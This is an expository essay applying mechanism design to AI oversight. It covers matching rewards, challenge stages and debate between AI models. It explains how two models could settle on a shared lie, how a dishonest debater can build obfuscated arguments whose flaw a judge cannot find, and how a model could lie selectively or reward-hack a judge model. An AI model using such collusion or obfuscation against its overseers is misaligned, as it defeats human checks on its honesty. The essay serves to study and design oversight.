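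In outline, each player reports its own preferences once and everyone's preferences many times. With a small probability, the designer uses a player's self-report to choose between lotteries, so lying in it lowers that player's expected payoff. The first player to contradict the self-reports in the repeated reports pays a small fine. Each repeated report decides only a small part of the outcome, so the fine outweighs anything a player could gain by being the first to lie.

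Katok, Sefton and Yavas (2002), in *Implementation by Iterative Dominance and Backward Induction*, tested a game in which two players each choose a or b. They get 100 points each if both choose a, 200 each if both choose b, and nothing if their choices differ. The designer wants both to choose a, although they earn more from b. The designer has each player submit a sequence of ten choices and awards a tenth of the usual points for each position, so each player gets 20 points where both chose b and 10 where both chose a. The player whose first b comes earlier is fined 50 points, and both are fined if their first b's come at the same position.

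This table shows a player's earnings from the first position, together with any fine. It leaves out the earnings from the other nine positions, which are the same in both columns.

| Other player's first choice | Player starts with b | Player starts with a |
|---|---|---|
| b | 20 − 50 = −30 | 0 |
| a | 0 − 50 = −50 | at least 10 − 50 = −40 |

Starting with a is better by at least 10 points in either case, so every sequence that starts with b is strictly dominated. If both players understand this, each knows the other will start with a. The fine then depends on the second position, where the same calculation applies. Ten rounds of elimination leave only the sequence of ten a's, so each player earns 100 points and neither is fined.

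Without the split, a fine of 50 would not change the outcome. Two players who both chose b would each keep 150 points after the fine, and either one who switched to a would get nothing. The fine would have to exceed 200 to rule out b. In general it must exceed 200/T, where T is the number of pieces, so a designer who uses many pieces can set a very small fine.

The designer of this game knows in advance which choice is wrong, but a developer who wants true answers does not know in advance which answers are wrong. Abreu and Matsushima's general mechanism gets its reference point from the players' reports about their own preferences. Models whose preferences depend only on reward have the same preferences in every state, so the developer needs another reference point, such as occasional checks.

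The two reporters each earn 1 point for matching. Suppose the developer can establish the truth about a random 5 percent of answers after the models have reported, and deducts 1 point for each false report among them. The expected deduction for a lie is only 0.05 points. If both models report the same lie, each averages 0.95 points, while a model that switches to the truth alone gets 0, so the lie is still an equilibrium.

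Now suppose each model reports on the same answer 25 times, and each matching pair of reports earns 0.04. When the developer checks an answer, the 1-point fine applies only to the model whose first false report came earlier, or to both if they tie. If the other model's first report is false, matching it earns 0.04 but loses 0.05 in expected fines, while a truthful report earns nothing and avoids the fine. If the other model's first report is true, lying forfeits the 0.04 and makes the lying model the one that would be fined. The first report should therefore be truthful in either case, and repeating the argument for each later report leaves only truthful reporting after 25 rounds of elimination.

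The developer could also drop the matching reward and penalize every false report that a check uncovers. Truthful reporting would then be best without any chain of reasoning, so the split is useful only if the matching reward has another purpose, such as giving the models feedback on answers that nobody checks. The split also works only if the models can treat the 25 reports as separate decisions. A model that gives the same report in every position in effect makes one choice, and if both models do this, the shared lie yields 0.95 again.

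### Whether players follow the chain of reasoning

Glazer and Rosenthal (1992) objected that people would not carry out so many rounds of elimination. They used a game like the one above, where the designer tries to move players away from an outcome that is better for both of them and easier to agree on. Sefton and Yavaş (1996) recount in *Abreu–Matsushima Mechanisms* that Glazer and Rosenthal suspected players "would abandon the logic of iterated dominance in favor of the focal point".

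Abreu and Matsushima (1992), in *A response to Glazer and Rosenthal*, answered that conventional decision theory accepts this kind of reasoning. Their critics had pointed to paradoxes about players who are all known to be rational, and Abreu and Matsushima replied that in their mechanism everyone moves at once. They also suggested that a designer could explain the mechanism to the players. Neither side had experimental evidence.

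In Sefton and Yavaş's first experiment, two players earned 480 points each if both chose red and 240 each if both chose blue. The experimenters wanted both to choose blue. When 24 people played this game once without any mechanism, 22 chose red. The experimenters then split the game into 4, 8 or 12 pieces and took 90 points from whichever player chose red first. Thirty people played each version, with one practice round, 14 paid rounds and a new partner each time.

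With 8 or 12 pieces, the only strategy that survives elimination is to choose blue throughout. In the last seven rounds, only one sequence in thirty was all blue. Nearly all participants began with blue and switched to red after about three or four choices, however long the sequence was. Splitting the game into more pieces therefore lowered the share of blue choices, although in theory it should have strengthened the mechanism. The version with 4 pieces worked best, even though its fine was too small to exclude the other equilibria. By the final round, 29 of the 30 participants chose blue throughout.

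A second experiment used a game in which both players would be better off choosing blue, but red was less risky. With 4 pieces, 43 percent of sequences across the paid rounds were entirely blue, and with 12 pieces, 38 percent were. With 8 pieces, no sequences were entirely blue by the final round. The 12-piece version did much better than in the first experiment, though most participants still didn't play as the theory predicts. Sefton and Yavaş had not explained the theory's reasoning to participants, partly because doing so might have revealed what the experimenters hoped to see.

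Katok and colleagues ran five sessions of the ten-piece game and found more improvement with practice. Participants avoided, 95 percent of the time, the sequences that the first round of elimination rules out. Yet in the first paid round, none of the 43 pairs had both members choose a throughout. By the last round, 30 percent did. This share varied widely between sessions. Over the last seven rounds, it was zero in two sessions and 59 percent in another.

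Katok and colleagues also tested a sequential version, which Glazer and Perry (1996) had proposed because they thought people would understand it more easily. The players take turns and see each other's earlier choices, and the last player to choose b pays a fine. The reasoning runs backward from the final move. The second player should end with a to avoid the fine, so the first player should too, and so on back to the start. Only 18 percent of pairs reached the predicted outcome in the last round. The difference between the two versions was mostly not statistically significant, and it didn't support the idea that taking turns helps.

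These experiments measure how people reason about unfamiliar games, but a trained model doesn't have to work out the whole chain in advance. In the ten-piece game, suppose both players choose a four times and then switch to b. Each earns 40 + 120 − 50 = 110 points. If one player instead switches after five a's, that player loses a match worth 20 but avoids the fine and earns 140, which makes this the best reply to a partner who switches after four. A training procedure that keeps finding better replies could extend the run of a's one position at a time, much as Katok and colleagues' participants did with practice. Whether training follows this path depends on how the models learn.

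A developer would also have to balance the size of the fine against the number of pieces, because more pieces allow a smaller fine but shrink each step's reward and lengthen the chain. With 25 reports, the models in the matching example gain only 0.01 in expected reward by telling the truth in the first position when the other model lies. Random variation in rewards could easily hide a difference that small, particularly because it comes from fines that occur on one answer in twenty. The developer could enlarge the difference by checking more answers or raising the fine, which would also reduce the need to split the reward.

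Chen, Kunimoto and colleagues combined the two approaches in *Maskin meets Abreu and Matsushima* (2022). They allow the designer to use lotteries and small payments, and prove that Maskin monotonicity is then both necessary and sufficient for full implementation by a finite mechanism, including when players randomize. The mechanism needs no integer or modulo game, and in equilibrium it always produces exactly the outcome the designer wants and makes no payments. This answers Jackson's objection for goals that satisfy Maskin monotonicity but, unlike virtual implementation, does not extend the range of goals that can be implemented.

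### Adding a challenge stage

*Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Moore and Repullo, 1988) removes bad equilibria by having players move in stages. Like Ben-Porath and Lipman's challenge mechanism, the approach relies on subgame-perfect equilibrium. With at least three players who all value some good, such as money, it can implement any goal that assigns one outcome to each state, even if the goal isn't monotonic. It also works with two players if the designer can destroy enough of the good as a punishment. The mechanism never needs more than three stages.

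For example, a buyer and a seller might both know whether a product is worth 100 or 60 to the buyer, and supplying it costs the seller nothing. They agreed beforehand on a price of 80 if the value is 100 and 50 if it is 60, but a court can't observe the value. This pricing goal isn't monotonic. When the value rises from 60 to 100, buying at 50 becomes more attractive to the buyer and no less attractive to the seller, so monotonicity would require the price to stay at 50. By Maskin's theorem, no mechanism in which they move simultaneously can fully implement the goal in Nash equilibrium.

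A three-stage contract can remove the unwanted equilibria. The buyer first announces "high" or "low". After "high", the buyer and seller trade at 80 and the contract ends. After "low", the seller can either accept and trade at 50, or challenge. If the seller challenges, the buyer pays a fine of 40 and then chooses whether to buy at 85. If the buyer buys, the seller receives both the price and the fine. If the buyer refuses, the seller also pays a fine of 40, and an outside party keeps both fines. The table lists the buyer's payoff first.

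| What happens | Value is 100 | Value is 60 |
|---|---|---|
| Buyer says "high" | 20, 80 | −20, 80 |
| Buyer says "low", seller accepts | 50, 50 | 10, 50 |
| Seller challenges, buyer buys | −25, 125 | −65, 125 |
| Seller challenges, buyer refuses | −40, −40 | −40, −40 |

The buyer's response to the offer at 85 reveals the value, because the buyer prefers to accept if the value is 100 and refuse if it is 60. The seller therefore gains by challenging a false "low" and loses by challenging a true one. A buyer with a high value expects −25 from lying and 20 from telling the truth, and so tells the truth.

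As in Ben-Porath and Lipman's mechanism, a lie could survive in ordinary Nash equilibrium, here because the buyer plans to refuse the offer at 85 if challenged. But when the value is 100, refusing would leave the buyer 15 worse off than buying, so subgame-perfect equilibrium excludes this empty threat.

The contract also has to prevent the buyer and seller from renegotiating afterward. If the buyer refuses when the value is 100, the product goes unsold even though both would gain from a sale. Suppose they then agree to trade at 50. The buyer ends up with −40 + 50 = 10, which is better than the −25 from buying at 85, so the threat to refuse becomes credible. The seller also ends up with 10 after a challenge, and so would rather accept the lie and get 50. Maskin and Sjöström discuss this weakness, which is serious for contracts between two parties. A training program can prevent renegotiation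 more easily because it controls the rewards and can make fines final, provided the models have no other way to trade favors.

The developer would still need a last-stage choice that depends on the state. The buyer's choice depends on the state because the state includes the product's value to the buyer. A model that wants only reward would treat the offer the same way in both states unless evidence or a check affected its reward. Ben-Porath and Lipman make the choice depend on the state by asking the challenged player for proof instead of offering it a purchase.

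Training could get stuck if challenges are too rare for the challenged model to learn how to respond. The developer could start some episodes at the last stage, so that a buyer with a high value learns to accept the offer before the seller decides whether to challenge.

### Slight uncertainty about the state

The buyer and seller must also be certain of the value, and each must be certain that the other is. Suppose instead that each privately sees a signal of the value that is correct 99 percent of the time. The two possible values are equally likely beforehand, and the signals err independently.

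If the buyer always reports its signal truthfully, a seller who saw a high signal and hears "low" concludes that the buyer saw a low one. The signals are equally reliable, so the product is equally likely to be worth 100 or 60, and its expected value is 80. A buyer with a low signal would therefore refuse to pay 85, even after learning that the seller's signal was high. The seller expects to lose 40 by challenging, so it accepts the price of 50. A buyer who saw a high signal can then also say "low" without being challenged and save 30, so truthful reporting is no longer an equilibrium.

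The same reasoning applies if the signals are correct 99.99 percent of the time. A false "low" can only be a lie when both players know the value for certain, but with even a tiny chance of error, a seller who expects honesty interprets it as an honest mistake that is not worth challenging.

*Subgame-Perfect Implementation Under Information Perturbations* (Aghion, Fudenberg and colleagues, 2012) proves that arbitrarily small uncertainty of this kind prevents Moore and Repullo's mechanism from producing truthful reports, even approximately. It also proves that if any mechanism with stages implements a goal that isn't Maskin monotonic, some arbitrarily small uncertainty gives that mechanism an equilibrium with an unwanted outcome. *Implementation with Near-Complete Information* (Chung and Ely, 2003) had reached a similar conclusion about mechanisms that rely on players avoiding dominated strategies.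 These mechanisms can implement many nonmonotonic goals when everyone knows the state, but they can implement only monotonic goals if the designer also wants good outcomes when the players are almost certain of the state.

This matters for any training setup in which one model is meant to challenge another's false claims, because two models will sometimes read the same evidence differently. The challenger must be able to win when the other model is sincerely wrong as well as when it is lying. In the contract it can't, because the outcome of a challenge depends on what the buyer believes. Having a judge settle the challenge by checking evidence avoids this problem, as long as the evidence reveals the true state whatever the challenged model believes.

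*The Role of Bounded Rationality and Imperfect Information in Subgame Perfect Implementation* (Aghion, Fehr and colleagues, 2018) tested a Moore–Repullo mechanism with human buyers and sellers. A substantial number of buyers lied even when both sides knew the value for certain. Many expected to profit from lying because they didn't trust sellers to respond rationally. When the experimenters added slight uncertainty about the value, lying became more frequent and more persistent.

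Fehr, Powell and Wilkening (2021) found another cause in *Behavioral Constraints on the Design of Subgame-Perfect Implementation Mechanisms*. Large fines led people to retaliate against those who had challenged them, even when the challenge was justified. In the contract above, a buyer caught lying can retaliate by refusing the offer at 85, which costs the buyer only 15 but costs the seller 165. A seller who expects this will not challenge the lie. Fehr and colleagues added a preference for reciprocity to the theory and used it to design a different mechanism, which produced high rates of truth-telling.

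A model that optimizes only for its own reward would have no reason to retaliate. A model that also gained from the other model's losses, as it would in a zero-sum game, might have one. If the buyer in the contract valued each point the seller lost at 0.1 points, it would gain 16.5 points by refusing and lose only 15. The developer could guard against this by making a buyer with a high value lose much more by refusing, for instance by lowering the price in the last stage. But if the price fell below 60, a buyer with a low value would accept the offer too, and the seller would gain by challenging true reports.

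## Debate between two AI systems

In debate, two models try to expose flaws in each other's claims, and a judge who knows less than either model picks the winner. One model's win is the other's loss, so the models can't both gain by agreeing on a lie. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the method in *AI safety via debate* (2018) for questions that people can't answer or check on their own.

### The 2018 proposal

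A debate has five steps:

1. Both models see a question.
2. Each model states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The models take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the debate and decides which model won.
5. The training program rewards the winner at the loser's expense, so each model learns to maximize its chance of winning.

After training, the developer can stop at step 2 and use the answer.

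Suppose two AI systems, Alice and Bob, debate where a traveler should go on vacation. Alice suggests Alaska and Bob suggests Bali. Alice replies that the traveler's passport won't arrive in time for Bali, and Bob replies that an expedited service takes only two weeks. The debate follows a single line of argument, so it stays short even if a full comparison of the two destinations would be very long.

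Irving and colleagues also give a mathematical example. Alice states how many prime numbers there are below an enormous number. If Bob disagrees, he asks for the count in each half of the range and says which count is wrong. They keep halving the range until they disagree about whether a single number is prime, which the judge checks. A range of 2¹⁰⁰ numbers takes about a hundred halvings. More generally, Irving and colleagues prove that optimal play in such debates can solve any problem in PSPACE with a judge who needs only a moderate amount of time. PSPACE is the class of problems that a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes.

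The proposal rests on the empirical claim that in debate it is "harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues hope that, if this is true, both models will try to tell the truth in every Nash equilibrium, which is close to full implementation. They also hope that the models will stay honest when play is only near an equilibrium, but they call this hope "far from a solid argument".

Like the mechanisms that rely on evidence, debate needs something the judge can check and the models can't fake. Irving and colleagues note that debating whether a coin landed heads is useless if nobody ever reveals the coin.

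### What zero-sum rewards guarantee

Since debate is a two-player zero-sum game, all its equilibria have the same value. Players can also mix strategies from different equilibria. To see why, let u be the first player's payoff, so that the second player gets −u, and let (s₁, s₂) and (t₁, t₂) be two equilibria. Neither player can gain by switching alone, so

u(s₁, s₂) ≥ u(t₁, s₂) ≥ u(t₁, t₂) ≥ u(s₁, t₂) ≥ u(s₁, s₂).

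The chain begins and ends with the same number, so all four payoffs are equal. The pair (s₁, t₂) is also an equilibrium, because the first player can't get more than u(t₁, t₂) against t₂, the second can't push u below u(s₁, s₂) against s₁, and both numbers equal u(s₁, t₂).

A debater's strategy belongs to an equilibrium exactly when it guarantees the value of the game against every possible opponent. Debaters therefore can't miscoordinate like reporters in the matching game, where a truthful reporter paired with an inverting one earns nothing.

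In the prime-counting game, this keeps Alice honest. If she gives the true count, she wins whatever Bob does, so all of Bob's strategies are equilibrium strategies. Alice's strategy must therefore win against all of them. A false count would lose to a Bob who challenges it correctly, so Alice tells the truth in every equilibrium. Bob may still lie, but his lies don't change the verdict.

Equal values across equilibria are also useful when each debater has to argue for a fixed side. *Designing Rules for Choosing a Winner in a Debate* (Heckett and Conitzer, 2025) describes a politician who consults two economists with opposite views on the minimum wage. One side has 32 historical examples in its favor and the other has 8, but the politician doesn't know which side has more. Each economist may cite four examples, which the politician can check, and the winner determines the policy. Each economist's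 chance of winning is the same in every equilibrium, so the politician's error rate is too.

The politician can keep that error rate low by ranking all possible sets of four examples at random beforehand and favoring the side that presents the higher-ranked one. The stronger side can form 35,960 sets and the weaker side only 70, so the weaker side has the highest-ranked set about 0.2 percent of the time. Heckett and Conitzer prove that deciding whether a perfect rule exists is NP-complete, so no known method can do it efficiently in general.

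In the 2018 proposal, however, the models choose which answers to defend. Irving and colleagues prefer this setup because it doesn't require either model to fool the judge. But the value of the game then measures how often each model wins, not which answers they give. If an honest strategy is an equilibrium strategy, so is any dishonest strategy that secures the same value.

### How much honesty has to pay

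A small game shows when this happens. Each debater either gives the honest answer or lies. If both do the same thing, each wins with probability ½. If only one is honest, that debater wins with probability ½ + m, where m is honesty's advantage over lying. The table lists one debater's payoff, which is its probability of winning minus ½. The other debater's payoff is the negative of this.

| | Other is honest | Other lies |
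|---|---|---|
| Honest | 0 | m |
| Lies | −m | 0 |

If m is positive, honesty is better whatever the other debater does, so the only equilibrium is for both to be honest. If m is zero, every pair of strategies is an equilibrium. If m is negative, the only equilibrium is for both to lie. The value of the game is zero in all three cases, so a developer who sees each model win half its debates can't tell whether the models are honest.

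Suppose the debaters are honest with probabilities h₁ and h₂. The first debater's payoff is then m(h₁ − h₂), where m is the margin, so it rises with h₁ at the rate m whatever the value of h₂. A positive margin therefore gives each debater a reason to become honest even when the other always lies, which the matching reward does not.

The incentive to be honest may be weak, though. If both debaters lie, either could gain a margin m by switching to honesty, so shared lying is an approximate equilibrium whenever m is no larger than the tolerance ε. If m is larger than ε, each debater can still lie in up to a fraction ε/m of debates. If ε is 0.01, each can lie in up to 5 percent of debates when m is 0.2, and in up to half of them when m is 0.02.

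The margin also differs between questions. Irving and colleagues tested debate on images of handwritten digits that the judge, a small neural network, could not see. Each debater named a digit, and they took turns revealing six pixels in total. The judge identified 59.4 percent of the digits from six random pixels. In debates played out by a search algorithm, the honest side won on 88.9 percent of the images, even though the other side could use whichever lie worked best. A lie won on the other 11.1 percent, and passing off a 5 as an 8 or a 4 as a 9 was especially easy. A model that learned to recognize images where a lie wins would do best by lying about them and telling the truth about the rest, so a positive average margin doesn't ensure honesty on every question.

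The rules also affect how often the honest side wins. It won on only 74.4 percent of the images when the dishonest side did not have to commit to a digit in advance.

Later experiments with language models also suggest that honesty often has an advantage. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, a single model was trained to please a judge model on mathematics problems with known answers. The judge's scores kept rising, while the model's accuracy soon peaked and then fell. Debate training reduced this problem. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *When does debate help a weak judge?* that debate worked better than advice from a single model, but only when the judge was above a certain level of ability.

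### Arguments with a flaw that nobody can find

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) reported on debates between people about physics problems. Barnes and Christiano had fixed several weaknesses in the rules, but found a dishonest tactic they couldn't prevent. A debater can make an obfuscated argument, which both sides know contains a flaw that neither can feasibly locate.

They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a published number with 617 digits. The debaters disagree about whether it has smaller prime factors. The honest debater presents a test showing that it does, along with a proof that the test is reliable. Such tests can show that a number has factors without finding them. The dishonest debater picks some number X and makes two claims:

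- RSA-2048 has no prime factor smaller than X.
- RSA-2048 has no prime factor larger than X.

The honest debater knows that at least one of these claims is false but can't tell which, because anyone who could reliably do so could locate the factors of the number. In the prime-counting game, Bob can tell which half's count is false because he can count the primes in each. Here, the honest debater has no such check, and each claim can be split again into smaller ranges. The dishonest debater can also claim that some step in the honest proof must be wrong but that it is unclear which.

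The method works for any false claim F. The dishonest debater chooses a statement A that is about as likely to be true as false, and asserts both "A" and "A implies F". Since F is false, exactly one of these assertions is false. The debater can defend each assertion in the same way, with a new statement of uncertain truth. After k rounds of splitting, the argument has 2ᵏ steps, and only one of them is false.

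Suppose the dishonest argument has N steps, one of them flawed, and the judge checks one step at random, tossing a coin if that step is correct. The honest debater then wins with probability ½ + 1/(2N). Ten rounds of splitting give 1,024 steps, which leaves a margin of about 0.0005 over even odds. With a margin this small, even a very small tolerance makes both debaters lying an approximate equilibrium. If the judge instead favors the dishonest argument 51 percent of the time when the checked step is correct, the margin becomes negative.

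Some scoring rules make the problem of overconfidence much worse. Suppose the honest debater says a step has a 99.9 percent chance of being correct, the dishonest one says it is certain, and whoever comes closer to the truth wins. The dishonest debater wins 1,023 times out of 1,024. Barnes and Christiano had already replaced such rules with one that rewards accurate probabilities. That removes the benefit of overconfidence, but a debater who exaggerates slightly still loses very little on average.

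A judge who could check every step would catch the lie, but such a judge could read the debaters' full arguments and would have little need for a debate. The PSPACE result doesn't solve the problem either, because it assumes debaters with unlimited computing power, who would always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano conclude that when debaters have limited computing power, the judge can essentially trust only conclusions that the debaters could verify with that power.

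"Debate update: Obfuscated arguments problem" suggests that the factoring example itself would not defeat debate, because the honest debater could probably persuade the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the proof. Honest and obfuscated arguments were harder to tell apart in physics. As far as the researchers could see, a debater could construct an obfuscated argument for every physics question they studied, and honest arguments were also long and depended on many steps. They had not systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws in the obfuscated arguments.

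*Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments* (2024) explains why the problem keeps returning. A model may reach an answer by a short computation that people can't follow, while a version they could follow would be too long for the model to write out. Debate is meant to explore only a small part of the long version, but natural ways of doing this allow obfuscated arguments. In prover-estimator debate, one model assigns probabilities to the other's claims, which is meant to remove the advantage of such arguments.

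### A judge with limited patience

Debates can also go wrong when the models know everything relevant but the judge can hear only some of it. Kovařík and Carey study this case in *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) and count a debate as truth-promoting only if every equilibrium gives a true answer.

In the main model, a long list of features describes the world, and the true answer to the question is a number between 0 and 1 that depends on some of them. The two debaters know all the features. Each gives an answer, and then they take turns revealing features until each has revealed N. The judge then estimates the answer from the revealed features, without accounting for the debaters' strategic choice of what to reveal. A debater's reward is the distance between the opponent's answer and this estimate, minus the distance between its own answer and the estimate.

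If the answer depends on at most N features, either debater can reveal all of them alone. The judge then reaches the truth, so the true answer is the only optimal one. This can fail with N + 1 relevant features. Suppose the question is whether an odd number of N + 1 coins landed heads. Either debater can keep at least one coin hidden, which leaves the judge's estimate at one half. One half is therefore the only optimal answer, and so the only equilibrium answer, but it is always wrong because the truth is either 0 or 1.

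In other cases, many answers are optimal. The judge's estimate may end up higher if the debater who wants a high estimate speaks last, and lower if the other debater does. Kovařík and Carey prove that when the speaking order is random, the optimal answers are those between these two estimates, and all are equally good on average.

This range can include almost every answer from 0 to 1. Suppose the coins are heavily weighted toward tails, but many of them landed heads this time. After each reveal, the judge assumes that the remaining coins are tails. Whoever speaks last can reverse the judge's opinion by revealing one more head, so almost any answer is optimal. This is like the small game with a margin of zero.

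A developer can check for this problem by running the same debate in both orders. If the rewards change a lot, the debate is probably far from promoting truth, because some optimal answer must be wrong by at least half the width of the range. A small change is less informative, since the question about fair coins gives the same estimate in either order.

The range shrinks to a single answer when the features are independent pieces of evidence, because their order doesn't matter and each side presents its strongest ones. That answer may still be wrong. Suppose a claim starts at even odds, two arguments for it each multiply the odds by four, and one argument against it divides them by four. All the evidence together gives the claim an 80 percent chance of being true. If each side can make only one argument, the opposing arguments cancel out and the judge stays at 50 percent. If each side can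 make up to two, the judge reaches 80 percent.

### Payoffs that reward conceding

Irving and colleagues considered rewarding both debaters for honesty, but rejected the idea because the developer has no independent definition of honesty. The debaters could work together on lies that sound consistent. Kovařík and Carey add that without zero-sum rewards, each debater might keep quiet about the other's flaws in return for the same favor.

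In *Debate Minus Factored Cognition*, the alignment researcher Abram Demski proposed having the judge score every turn instead of the whole debate. A debater gets 1 point for what looks like a decisive refutation of the previous argument, and the opponent who made that argument loses 2. Conceding scores 0. Demski assumed that every bad argument has a good refutation, and he wanted debaters to concede when they run out of honest replies.

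Suppose such a debater lies instead of conceding. With probability p the debate ends there, and otherwise the opponent refutes the lie. If the penalty for a refuted argument were only 1 point, lying would earn 1 − (1 − p) = p on average, which is better than conceding. With a penalty of 2 points, lying earns 1 − 2(1 − p) = 2p − 1 on average. If p is below one half, this is worse than conceding, so honesty is an equilibrium.

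Demski recognized that there might be other equilibria. Honest arguments may also have false refutations that convince the judge, and a debater who expects these may prefer to concede at once. Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, argued in the comments that the new payoffs introduced extra equilibria without solving anything. If the first debater lies, an honest refutation earns the second debater 1 point, provided the first debater has no convincing reply. But if the first debater can give a convincing false reply with probability q, the refutation is worth only 1 − 2q on average. When q is above one half, the second debater does better by conceding, and the lie stands. Demski agreed that this was a serious problem. Someone reading the transcripts couldn't detect it, because debaters in the honest equilibrium also concede as soon as they can.

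Shah thought ordinary zero-sum scoring could work if chains of refutations end. If honest debaters eventually reach arguments that nobody can convincingly refute, and the debate is long enough to get there, honesty is the only equilibrium. But if every argument, true or false, has a convincing refutation, nothing in the game distinguishes honest arguments from dishonest ones. Shah concluded that no scoring rule based on the judge's verdicts could then make honesty the only equilibrium. This is the same argument as the one about identical games. If only some chains go on forever, honesty usually scores well, but a dishonest strategy sometimes scores equally well.

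Demski pointed out that the rules must also force debaters to address each other's arguments. A debater defending "2 + 2 = 5" could ignore the honest proof, offer an endless argument of its own and demand that the opponent find the mistake. Shah replied that the debate could explore both arguments in parallel, which would take twice as much work.

In a later edit, Demski conceded that the post gave little reason to prefer non-zero-sum scoring. The main benefit of such scoring was to stop a dishonest debater from arguing forever, but if a debater can argue forever, the judge has no way to tell an honest equilibrium from a dishonest one. Demski still hoped for a weaker condition than Shah's, in which convincing lies exist but are harder to find during training than honest refutations. Honesty would then depend on how the models learn, since the equilibria alone would not ensure it.

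### Debaters who dislike changing their minds

Debates can have many equilibria even if both sides value the truth. Handfield, García and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Dilemmas in Rational Debate*, model two debaters who start with random beliefs about several propositions. An argument of the form "p, therefore q" rules out every set of beliefs in which p is true and q is false. A debater whose beliefs an argument rules out moves to the nearest set that remains. Each debater's payoff is

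w·v − d,

where v is its number of true beliefs at the end, d is the number of times it changed its mind about a proposition, and w is the weight it gives to truth. A developer who rewarded models for accurate final answers but penalized them for changing position would create similar incentives.

The debaters can choose among sixteen ways of building arguments from their own or each other's beliefs, or they can refuse to debate. In examples with three propositions, Handfield and colleagues found that mutual refusal was an equilibrium at all four values of w they list, from 2.5 to 9.5. If one side refuses, the debate ends whatever the other does, and both keep their random beliefs, half of which are true on average. When w was 9.5, there was also an equilibrium in which both debaters argued in the way best for finding the truth. At two intermediate values, there was an equilibrium in which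 one debater argued this way while the other chose a milder approach that was less likely to upset its own beliefs.

Debaters' beliefs can become less accurate as w, the weight they place on the truth, rises, even though Handfield and colleagues always selected the equilibrium that was best for the truth. This can happen at values of w for which the debaters have no stable pair of fixed strategies and must randomize. In such an equilibrium, each debater's choices must keep the other indifferent between its options. If both care more about the truth, each must more often choose arguments that are less helpful to the other to maintain that indifference.

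## Debate with probability estimates

An obfuscated argument succeeds in ordinary debate because the honest debater has to point to a flaw that nobody can find. *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving et al., 2026) removes that requirement. A prover model still breaks its claim into smaller ones, but an estimator model only has to estimate how likely each one is to be true. The prover then has to show that one of these probabilities is wrong. If neither model can locate the flaw, the prover can't show this and gains nothing from hiding the flaw.

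Brown-Cohen and colleagues define a debate protocol as successful if every equilibrium of the game leads the prover to answer almost all questions correctly, a standard close to full implementation. They published the protocol in June 2025 and corrected an error in the main theorem in July 2026.

### The rules, round by round

Alice is the prover and Bob is the estimator. The debate has d rounds and then a check by a human judge. A number ρ, fixed in advance, limits how fragile Alice's arguments may be.

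1. Alice answers a question with yes or no.
2. Bob states the probability that the right answer is yes. The program draws yes or no at random with that probability, and pays Alice 1/ρ^(d+1) if the draw matches her answer.
3. Alice bets that Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She also breaks the claim into q subclaims that together settle whether it is true.
4. Bob gives a probability for each subclaim in turn, taking into account how the earlier ones came out. The program draws "true" or "false" for each one with the probability Bob gave, and works out what the draws imply for the claim.
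5. If Alice bet "too low", she receives the implied result (1 for true, 0 for false) minus Bob's earlier probability for the claim, multiplied by a weight. If she bet "too high", she receives the reverse. "About right" pays nothing.
6. Alice picks one subclaim, which becomes the claim for the next round. The weight rises by a factor of ρ.
7. After d rounds, the judge decides the remaining subclaim, and Alice's last bet pays according to the judge's verdict, with a weight of 1.

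Bob loses whatever Alice gains, so the game is zero-sum. With ρ = 4 and d = 3, the first payment is 1/256, the three rounds have weights of 1/64, 1/16 and 1/4, and the judge's verdict has a weight of 1.

The bets in each round test whether Bob is consistent. If he gives a claim a probability of 90 percent, but gives its subclaims probabilities that together imply 40 percent, Alice can bet "too high" and gain 0.5 times the weight on average. Alice has to be consistent too, because when the debate reaches the judge, she must supply the evidence without seeing the rest of the debate, so she can't tailor it to what came before.

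### Why hiding a flaw stops paying

Brown-Cohen and colleagues consider a prover who breaks a false claim into, say, 10 subclaims. Exactly one subclaim is false, and neither model knows which. In ordinary debate, Bob must attack one subclaim, and nine times in ten he picks a true one. In the new protocol, he can give the main claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 90 percent.

Bob can make these numbers consistent by taking the earlier draws into account, even though ten independent claims with a 90 percent chance each would all be true only about a third of the time. He gives the first subclaim a 1 in 10 chance of being false. If it comes out true, he gives the second a 1 in 9 chance, and so on. If the first nine all come out true, he says the tenth is certainly false. Exactly one draw is then always false, which agrees with his probability of zero for the main claim, so Alice can't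 win the consistency bet.

Alice then picks a subclaim for the next round. As far as she can tell, it has a 90 percent chance of being true, which matches Bob's estimate. If she bets that his estimate is too low, she gains 0.1 nine times in ten and loses 0.9 otherwise, so her average gain is zero before weighting. If she hides another flaw in the same way, Bob's typical error shrinks to about 1 in 100. Alice's first reward is also zero, because Bob assigned zero probability to her false answer. An honest answer could have earned her 1/256.

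### Which honest arguments survive

Bob could use the same tactic against a true claim by denying it and spreading his doubt thinly over the subclaims, so that no single probability is far off. Whether this works depends on the argument.

An argument is ρ-stable if an error of at most e in Bob's overall probability for each subclaim can change the implied probability of the main claim by at most ρe. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (Li, Xun and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a claim that holds if most published papers on a subject support it. If two thirds of the papers support it, a quarter of the supporters would have to be wrong to overturn the majority, so ρ is 4. If only 50 of 99 papers support it, one wrong paper is enough, so ρ is 50. If a claim requires all n subclaims to be true, ρ is n.

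Suppose Alice's answer is true, her argument is 4-stable at every step, and Bob denies it completely. He can avoid a penalty in one round only by passing an error on to the next, where the weight is higher.

| Where Bob pays | Weight | Smallest error left | Cost to Bob |
|---|---|---|---|
| First round | 1/64 | 1 | 1/64 |
| Second round | 1/16 | 1/4 | 1/64 |
| Third round | 1/4 | 1/16 | 1/64 |
| Judge's verdict | 1 | 1/64 | 1/64 |

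His error shrinks by at most a factor of 4 per round while the weight grows by the same factor, so delay doesn't reduce the penalty. He avoids the first penalty of 1/256 by lying, but loses at least 1/64 as a result.

If Alice's true claim instead depends on ten subclaims all being true, and each of those on ten more, Bob can reduce his error tenfold in each round, to 1/1,000 by the time the judge decides. He loses 0.001 by denying the truth, but would have lost 1/256, or about 0.004, by admitting it. An honest Alice therefore does badly with this argument, even though everything in it is true.

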